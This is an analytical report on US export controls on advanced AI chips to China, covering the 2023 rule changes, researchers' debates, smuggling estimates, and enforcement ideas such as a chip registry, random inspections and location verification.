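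Dropping the data-exchange limit may have mattered more. The H20 exchanges data at 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the A800's rate. It also has faster memory than the H100, which helps when a finished model generates text, because the chip spends much of that time fetching data. SemiAnalysis found that one of the three new chips was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. BIS had written the rule mainly with training in mind, and the H20's low computing speed is a handicap for training.

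### What the CNAS researchers disagreed about

None of the seven opposed the update, but they expected different things from it. Scharre thought it aimed to cut China off from leading-edge chips without unduly constraining American business. He said the controls would "remain a moving target", which he considered necessary because the technology changes so quickly. He also repeated his earlier worry that foreign companies might drop American technology.

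Vivek Chilukuri argued that America could not stop China from getting advanced chips, just as it could not stop a poor and isolated North Korea from building a nuclear weapon. In his view, the government could only decide how long to slow China down and how much to sacrifice to do so. He thought it should give at least as much attention to chip factories, skilled immigration and chip research at home as to slowing China.

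His comparison makes the controls look weaker than they are. A country with a few bombs has most of what it wanted, but an AI developer needs many thousands of chips and has to replace them as better ones appear. A delay that would matter little for nuclear weapons could keep a Chinese company behind for as long as the controls hold. The comparison fits specialised military models better, since they need few chips.

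Emily Kilcrease, who directs CNAS's Energy, Economics and Security Program, called the controls justified but said they made it harder for the United States to compete globally. She named access to cloud computing as an unresolved problem. Fist had noted that the headquarters rule could keep Chinese cloud companies from buying controlled chips, but that Chinese customers could still rent them from American and other foreign companies. CSIS had found the Chinese company iFlyTek using A100s this way. BIS knew of the gap and asked for comments on possible rules, including know-your-customer checks.

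Kilcrease also saw "stronger alignment with key international partners" than a year before, while the Semiconductor Industry Association still complained of "overly broad, unilateral controls". They may have been talking about different goods. Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to limit exports of chipmaking equipment, but the thresholds for AI chips were American rules.

Other CNAS researchers worried about how the update would work in practice. Thomas Krueger warned that questions about cloud customers and end users could overload the officials who review licences. He also doubted the rules would catch many chips, because they were more lenient on consumer products. Sam Howell thought technology controls could backfire if they slowed innovation or kept out foreign talent. Bill Drexel welcomed the tighter limits on chipmaking tools but expected enforcement to remain difficult.

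### Too blunt and too leaky

Ten days before the update, Foreign Policy's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), which CNAS also carried, had criticized the existing controls more harshly. It argued that they were too broad because they applied to every buyer in China, including those with harmless commercial uses, and so threatened the American market share that gives Washington its influence over AI hardware. It also argued that they were too easy to evade, because a banned buyer could smuggle chips, rent them legally, steal a finished model or adapt an open one.

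The remedy in the essay's title is to rent out chips through the cloud. A provider can cut off a customer who rents chips but cannot recall chips it has sold, so renting could allow commercial use while keeping some control. But the essay also lists cloud access among the leaks, so the remedy depends on providers knowing who their customers are and, to some extent, what they are doing. The October 2023 rules did not require this. They addressed leaks more than bluntness, since they extended the controls to more chips, countries and companies.

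Some of the same concerns had come up in a CNAS working group with members from universities, industry and government. Hannah Kelley's June 2023 write-up, *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls*, reported that the United States could no longer control most technologies alone. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing international body for dual-use goods, works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block new controls. Kelley recommended a new group of like-minded democracies, and a unit in the Commerce Department to study the long-term economic effects of export controls. She also wanted the White House to state its security aims clearly, so that allies would not mistake the controls for protectionism.

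The working group found that companies want early notice of new controls, while officials fear it will let buyers stockpile. When companies complained about the speed of the 2022 rule, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment. BIS did consult its industry advisers extensively before choosing the 2023 thresholds, which may help explain why those thresholds exclude most gaming chips.

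Export controls on chips also do not stop an American investor from paying for a Chinese company to develop its own. Kilcrease had addressed this gap in April, when she testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. CNAS's *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023) summarises her proposals. She wanted the government to screen American investment in Chinese technology, starting with semiconductors, and to phase in the system while officials built up their knowledge. Her proposal addresses part of Chilukuri's point that China will keep trying to make what it cannot buy.

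### The rules since 2023

The 2023 update required chip factories to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and CSET expected this to make evasion much harder for Chinese designers. IFP later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million advanced chip dies through shell companies. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the factories' duties with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Later that year, the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China*.

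President Trump then reversed course, approving sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025 with a 25 percent surcharge, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025). TechInsights gives the chip's speed as 3,958 trillion operations a second, but that figure includes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the result and that BIS does not count. Without sparsity, the H200's TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the full-licence threshold and nearly seven times the H20's.

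The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second still need a licence for China, but BIS now reviews each application case by case. Sales to China may not exceed half of a product's American sales, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen remote users. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a data center outside China still faces a presumption of refusal, so it may have a better chance of getting them for one in China.

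This policy partly answers the complaint in Foreign Policy that the controls were too blunt, since it lets commercial buyers in China apply with some hope of success. It also resembles Scharre's preference in early 2023 for keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Janet Egan of CNAS rejected that reasoning in a later article, which CNAS summarises as arguing that selling chips cannot "trap China inside the American tech ecosystem". The surcharge also makes it harder to do what Kelley had urged, which was to convince allies that the controls are about security and not trade.

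Kilcrease's warning about the cloud has held up best. BIS did not address the problem until its data-center rule of November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described that rule as closing a loophole in the limits on physical sales. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also used the rule to restore earlier licence requirements for countries beyond China and to add Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Fist had expected the longer country list of 2023 to help against smuggling, but those five countries were not on it.

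Chilukuri's claim that China can be slowed but not stopped is harder to judge. DeepSeek's success is weak support for it, because the company trained its models largely on chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell. Its success shows how much the 2022 and 2023 thresholds let through, but little about what China could have done under tighter ones.

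## How many AI chips could be smuggled to China, and would random inspections show it?

Export thresholds determine which chips need a licence, but they don't stop buyers from lying about where the chips will go. CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) carried the opening of a Foreign Policy essay on this problem on 21 June 2023, four months before the update. Tim Fist, Lennart Heim of GovAI and Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote the essay. Restricted chips had already reached China's top nuclear weapons laboratory. The chips are small enough to fit in a shoebox, and it can take years to uncover a shell company that was set up in days.

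In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban*, Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) proposed random inspections. Sellers would register every controlled chip by its factory-assigned number, and BIS would check that a small random sample of chips were still with their registered owners. The paper estimated that 5,000 inspections a year, costing less than $5 million, would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand.

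The essay cited reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China just after mentioning small businesses that smuggled them, so a reader could easily assume that all of them were smuggled. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) explains that these chips were all Nvidia A100s and that most had entered legally before the controls of October 2022. In October 2023, Fist and Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy guessed in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or plausibly the low thousands. Their figure is far lower than the essay's because it counts only one year's illegal imports rather than every restricted chip in the country.

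Smuggling was also low because Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 instead. Grunewald and Aird thought that if enough of these were on sale, smuggling of A100s and H100s would almost stop. BIS restricted both the A800 and H800 13 days after they published on 4 October.

### What the forecast assumed

The CNAS working paper summarises and extends an earlier report by Grunewald and Michael Aird, who simulated two ways of getting chips into China in 2025. They assumed that people linked to the Chinese state would try to do so on a large scale and that the United States would take no new measures against them.

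In one smuggling scenario, shell companies in countries such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. Grunewald and Aird counted 21 distributors, expected 1.7 times as many by 2025, and gave each a 60 percent chance of selling to smugglers. They assumed three shell companies per distributor, each buying 100 chips a year. Their simulation produced a central estimate of 1,500 chips, with a 95 percent range of 10 to 190,000.

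In the other scenario, smugglers run about two genuine cloud companies as fronts. Each buys 8,000 chips a year from Nvidia or from server makers, sends 80 percent of them to China and rents out the rest to look legitimate. The simulation gave an estimate of 14,000 smuggled chips, with a range of 900 to 210,000. Multiplying the central assumptions gives about 12,500, which is close to that estimate. The same calculation for the shell companies gives about 6,300, roughly four times the reported 1,500, so the reported figure looks low given its own assumptions.

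Their overall estimate was 5,500 chips in 2025, with a range of 150 to 200,000. They put the chance of more than 25,000 at about 20 percent. By one estimate, OpenAI used about that many A100s to train GPT-4. The overall estimate is lower than the estimate for cloud fronts partly because they suspected that smuggling is harder in practice than it looks.

In their October paper, Fist and Grunewald estimated that a concerted effort would probably smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China a year. Their simulated outcomes ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips, with the top of the range equal to about 4 percent of projected world production in 2025. The range is so wide that almost no outcome could prove the forecast wrong. They claimed only that it showed large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible".

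They gave three reasons to expect smuggling to grow. China's government, companies and military would want more chips as AI became more powerful. The performance gap between the best chips and those China could buy legally would widen, because performance per dollar doubled about every two years while the export thresholds stayed fixed. And smugglers would have more chips to divert, since the market was growing by about 30 percent a year. Washington can slow the widening of that gap by changing its rules, as it did when it approved H200 sales in December 2025, but it has much less influence over China's demand.

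### The registry and the other recommendations

Fist and Grunewald noted that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. They recommended that BIS pilot a chip registry, an official record of who owns each exported AI chip, and inspect a random sample of the chips.

They also wanted exporters to screen the buyers of large orders more thoroughly, for example by visiting their data centers and requiring them by contract to get a licence before reselling. In an end-use check, officials visit or make inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as declared. BIS had made only about 1,000 of these checks in 2021, so they recommended that the US government encourage nine countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, to run their own.

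Finally, Congress should give BIS about $57 million more a year, on top of a 2023 budget of $191 million. The registry and inspections would take $10–12 million of this, and the rest would go towards modernising the bureau's enforcement.

Every two weeks, BIS would draw serial numbers from the registry to select chips for inspection. Owners would have to mail those chips to one of 30 American trade offices around the world, with too little notice to retrieve a chip from China. Staff would check the serial number, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. Fist and Grunewald expected little disruption because data centers already replace faulty chips. They estimated that 13 to 100 of every 2,000 chips fail each year, while the program would inspect one.

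### How many inspections are enough

Suppose that N of the S chips in the registry are missing. One random draw then picks a chip that is still in place with probability 1 − N/S, and n draws all do so with probability (1 − N/S)^n. To find at least one missing chip with probability p, BIS needs this many inspections:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald estimated that 1 million controlled chips had been exported. If 10,000 of them are missing, BIS would need ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or 229, random inspections for a 90 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing. Repeating this every half-year takes about 460 inspections a year, which they round to 500. If 10 million chips were abroad and 10,000 were missing, it would take about 5,000 a year.

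The 90 percent is the chance of finding a missing chip if 10,000 are gone. It is not the chance that nobody has smuggled 10,000, which also depends on how likely such smuggling was in the first place. Against smaller operations the same sample is much weaker:

| Missing chips out of 1 million | Chance that 229 inspections find one | Inspections needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 percent | 229 |
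| 3,000 | 50 percent | 766 |
| 1,000 | 20 percent | 2,301 |
| 100 | 2 percent | about 23,000 |

These smaller numbers matter because a leading model may need only thousands of chips, and Fist and Grunewald wanted to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. To find 100 missing chips, BIS would need about 46,000 inspections a year, more than the 30,000 possible under the largest version of their program.

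The chance of detecting smuggling grows with each round of inspections, because a smuggled chip stays missing. If 3,000 chips disappeared and BIS checked 229 chips at random every six months, it would have a 94 percent chance of discovering that at least one was missing within two years, but by then the buyer could have trained several models.

The formula also assumes that the registry is complete and that a smuggled chip always fails inspection. If an exporter never reports a sale, those chips can't be selected for inspection. An owner could report smuggled chips as destroyed, or sell them on paper to another shell company that soon vanishes. Fist and Grunewald suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer while such sales remained a small part of the market, but 1,250 purchases of eight chips would add up to 10,000 chips. But BIS could improve on the formula by concentrating its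 checks on risky buyers and inspecting trusted cloud companies less often.

Fist and Grunewald's cost estimate of $10–12 million is too low for a program of 30,000 inspections. Fixed costs come to $10.8 million a year, mostly for 33 staff at $300,000 each, with the rest for equipment and spare chips. Each inspection adds $200, so the total would be $10.9 million for 500 inspections, $11.8 million for 5,000 and about $17 million for 30,000. Even the largest program would cost less than a tenth of BIS's 2023 budget. Fist and Grunewald thought a pilot could cost under $1 million if BIS used some of its existing end-use checks, although 460 inspections would be nearly half the number of checks it made in 2021.

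### What happened in 2024 and after

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They restated their 2023 forecast as a 50 percent chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips that year if they made a concerted effort. The new median was 11 times as high. At that level, smuggling would have supplied about 10 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024. The estimates for that share ranged from 1 to 40 percent.

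Nobody had counted the smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from news reports and from 132 listings they found on Chinese online marketplaces, some of which were probably fake. For their main route, they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. But the news reports suggested an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of that range. At that rate, the 70 sellers that the Wall Street Journal found advertising would have moved 14,000 chips a year, which is a tenth of the median and close to the 2023 forecast.

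Grunewald and Fist had a reason for a higher estimate, since reporters had found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and could have missed larger ones. They also acknowledged that journalists are more likely to hear of big orders, which would make the typical seller smaller than the reports suggest. The evidence supports an estimate of tens of thousands of chips better than any particular figure above 100,000.

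In one smuggling case, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data center to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later. In other cases, sellers labelled shipments as tea or toys.

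Prosecutors have since alleged much larger schemes. In January 2025, Singapore's police arrested three people on suspicion of lying about the final destination of servers worth $390 million. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). At $50,000 per chip, the price in the Malaysian order, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. This is a rough conversion and the charges are unproven, but a single scheme of that size would far exceed the 2023 paper's central estimate. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes the smuggling as large-scale and says it undermines the export controls.

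Random inspections would have been most useful here because they can measure smuggling as well as detect it. Even a pilot could have distinguished 14,000 missing chips from 140,000. With 1 million chips in the registry, 229 inspections would turn up about 3 missing chips in the first case and about 32 in the second.

### From mailed chips to location checks

By 2025 Grunewald and Fist no longer proposed that owners mail in their chips. They wrote that smugglers can easily fool manual inspections, and that buyers can combine many small orders into a large cluster once the chips are in China. The Malaysian broker's rented data center supports their claim that inspections can be fooled when the inspection is a single visit, but it is weaker evidence against their earlier plan, in which BIS could ask for a particular chip months after any visit.

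They kept a simpler version of the registry, in which owners would notify BIS when they moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months. BIS could introduce this without new money or powers. But the shell companies in the 2023 simulation each bought only 100 chips a year, so the rule would miss most of them.

Their main technical proposal was location verification. A chip exchanges a signal with a trusted server whose position is known, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that completes a round trip with a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometers of it. A smuggler can delay the signal but can't speed it up to make the chip seem closer. Chip designers could add the feature through a software update and check every chip, which would avoid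 the weakness of small samples. A missing reply would still need investigation, because the chip may be broken or switched off.

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require such checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account.

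Opponents also fear that American companies would lose exports under the bill. Three security companies replied that reliable verification would speed up export approvals and open new markets, Sputnik reported, but they develop location technology and would profit from the law. In response to privacy concerns, Grunewald and Fist noted that the method reveals only a chip's approximate location and gives the designer no access to other data.

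In 2023, Grunewald and Aird expected similar complaints about a registry. They answered the objection that it meant too much central monitoring by arguing that large companies own almost all controlled chips, so the government would not be watching individuals. They thought the paperwork would occupy about one full-time employee at each exporter, since major sellers already track their sales. They conceded that exporters might file false reports, so they considered random inspections necessary.

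Some of the 2023 recommendations have advanced through other measures. The November 2026 rule extended licensing to four countries that Grunewald and Aird had listed as likely smuggling routes, including Malaysia and Singapore. This goes further than Fist and Grunewald's proposal to screen large orders, under which BIS would presume approval. Singapore, a partner country, has made arrests under its own laws, but these are not the regular checks that the working paper described.

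Fist and Grunewald had asked for an extra $57 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal year 2025, but in June 2025 its budget was still $191 million. The White House then requested $313 million for 2026, an increase about twice as large as the one they had sought. Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to grant it, estimating that smugglers could spend more than 15 times as much on their operations as BIS could on enforcing the chip controls. They argued that the increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties on as few as 2,100 smuggled H100s a year.

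In mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, compared with six months in the original bill. The department could choose location signals or settle for on-site audits.

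Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objected that the bill calls these audits "periodic" but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as the broker in Malaysia did. Fist and Grunewald's 90 percent figure holds only if owners cannot predict which chips BIS will ask to see.
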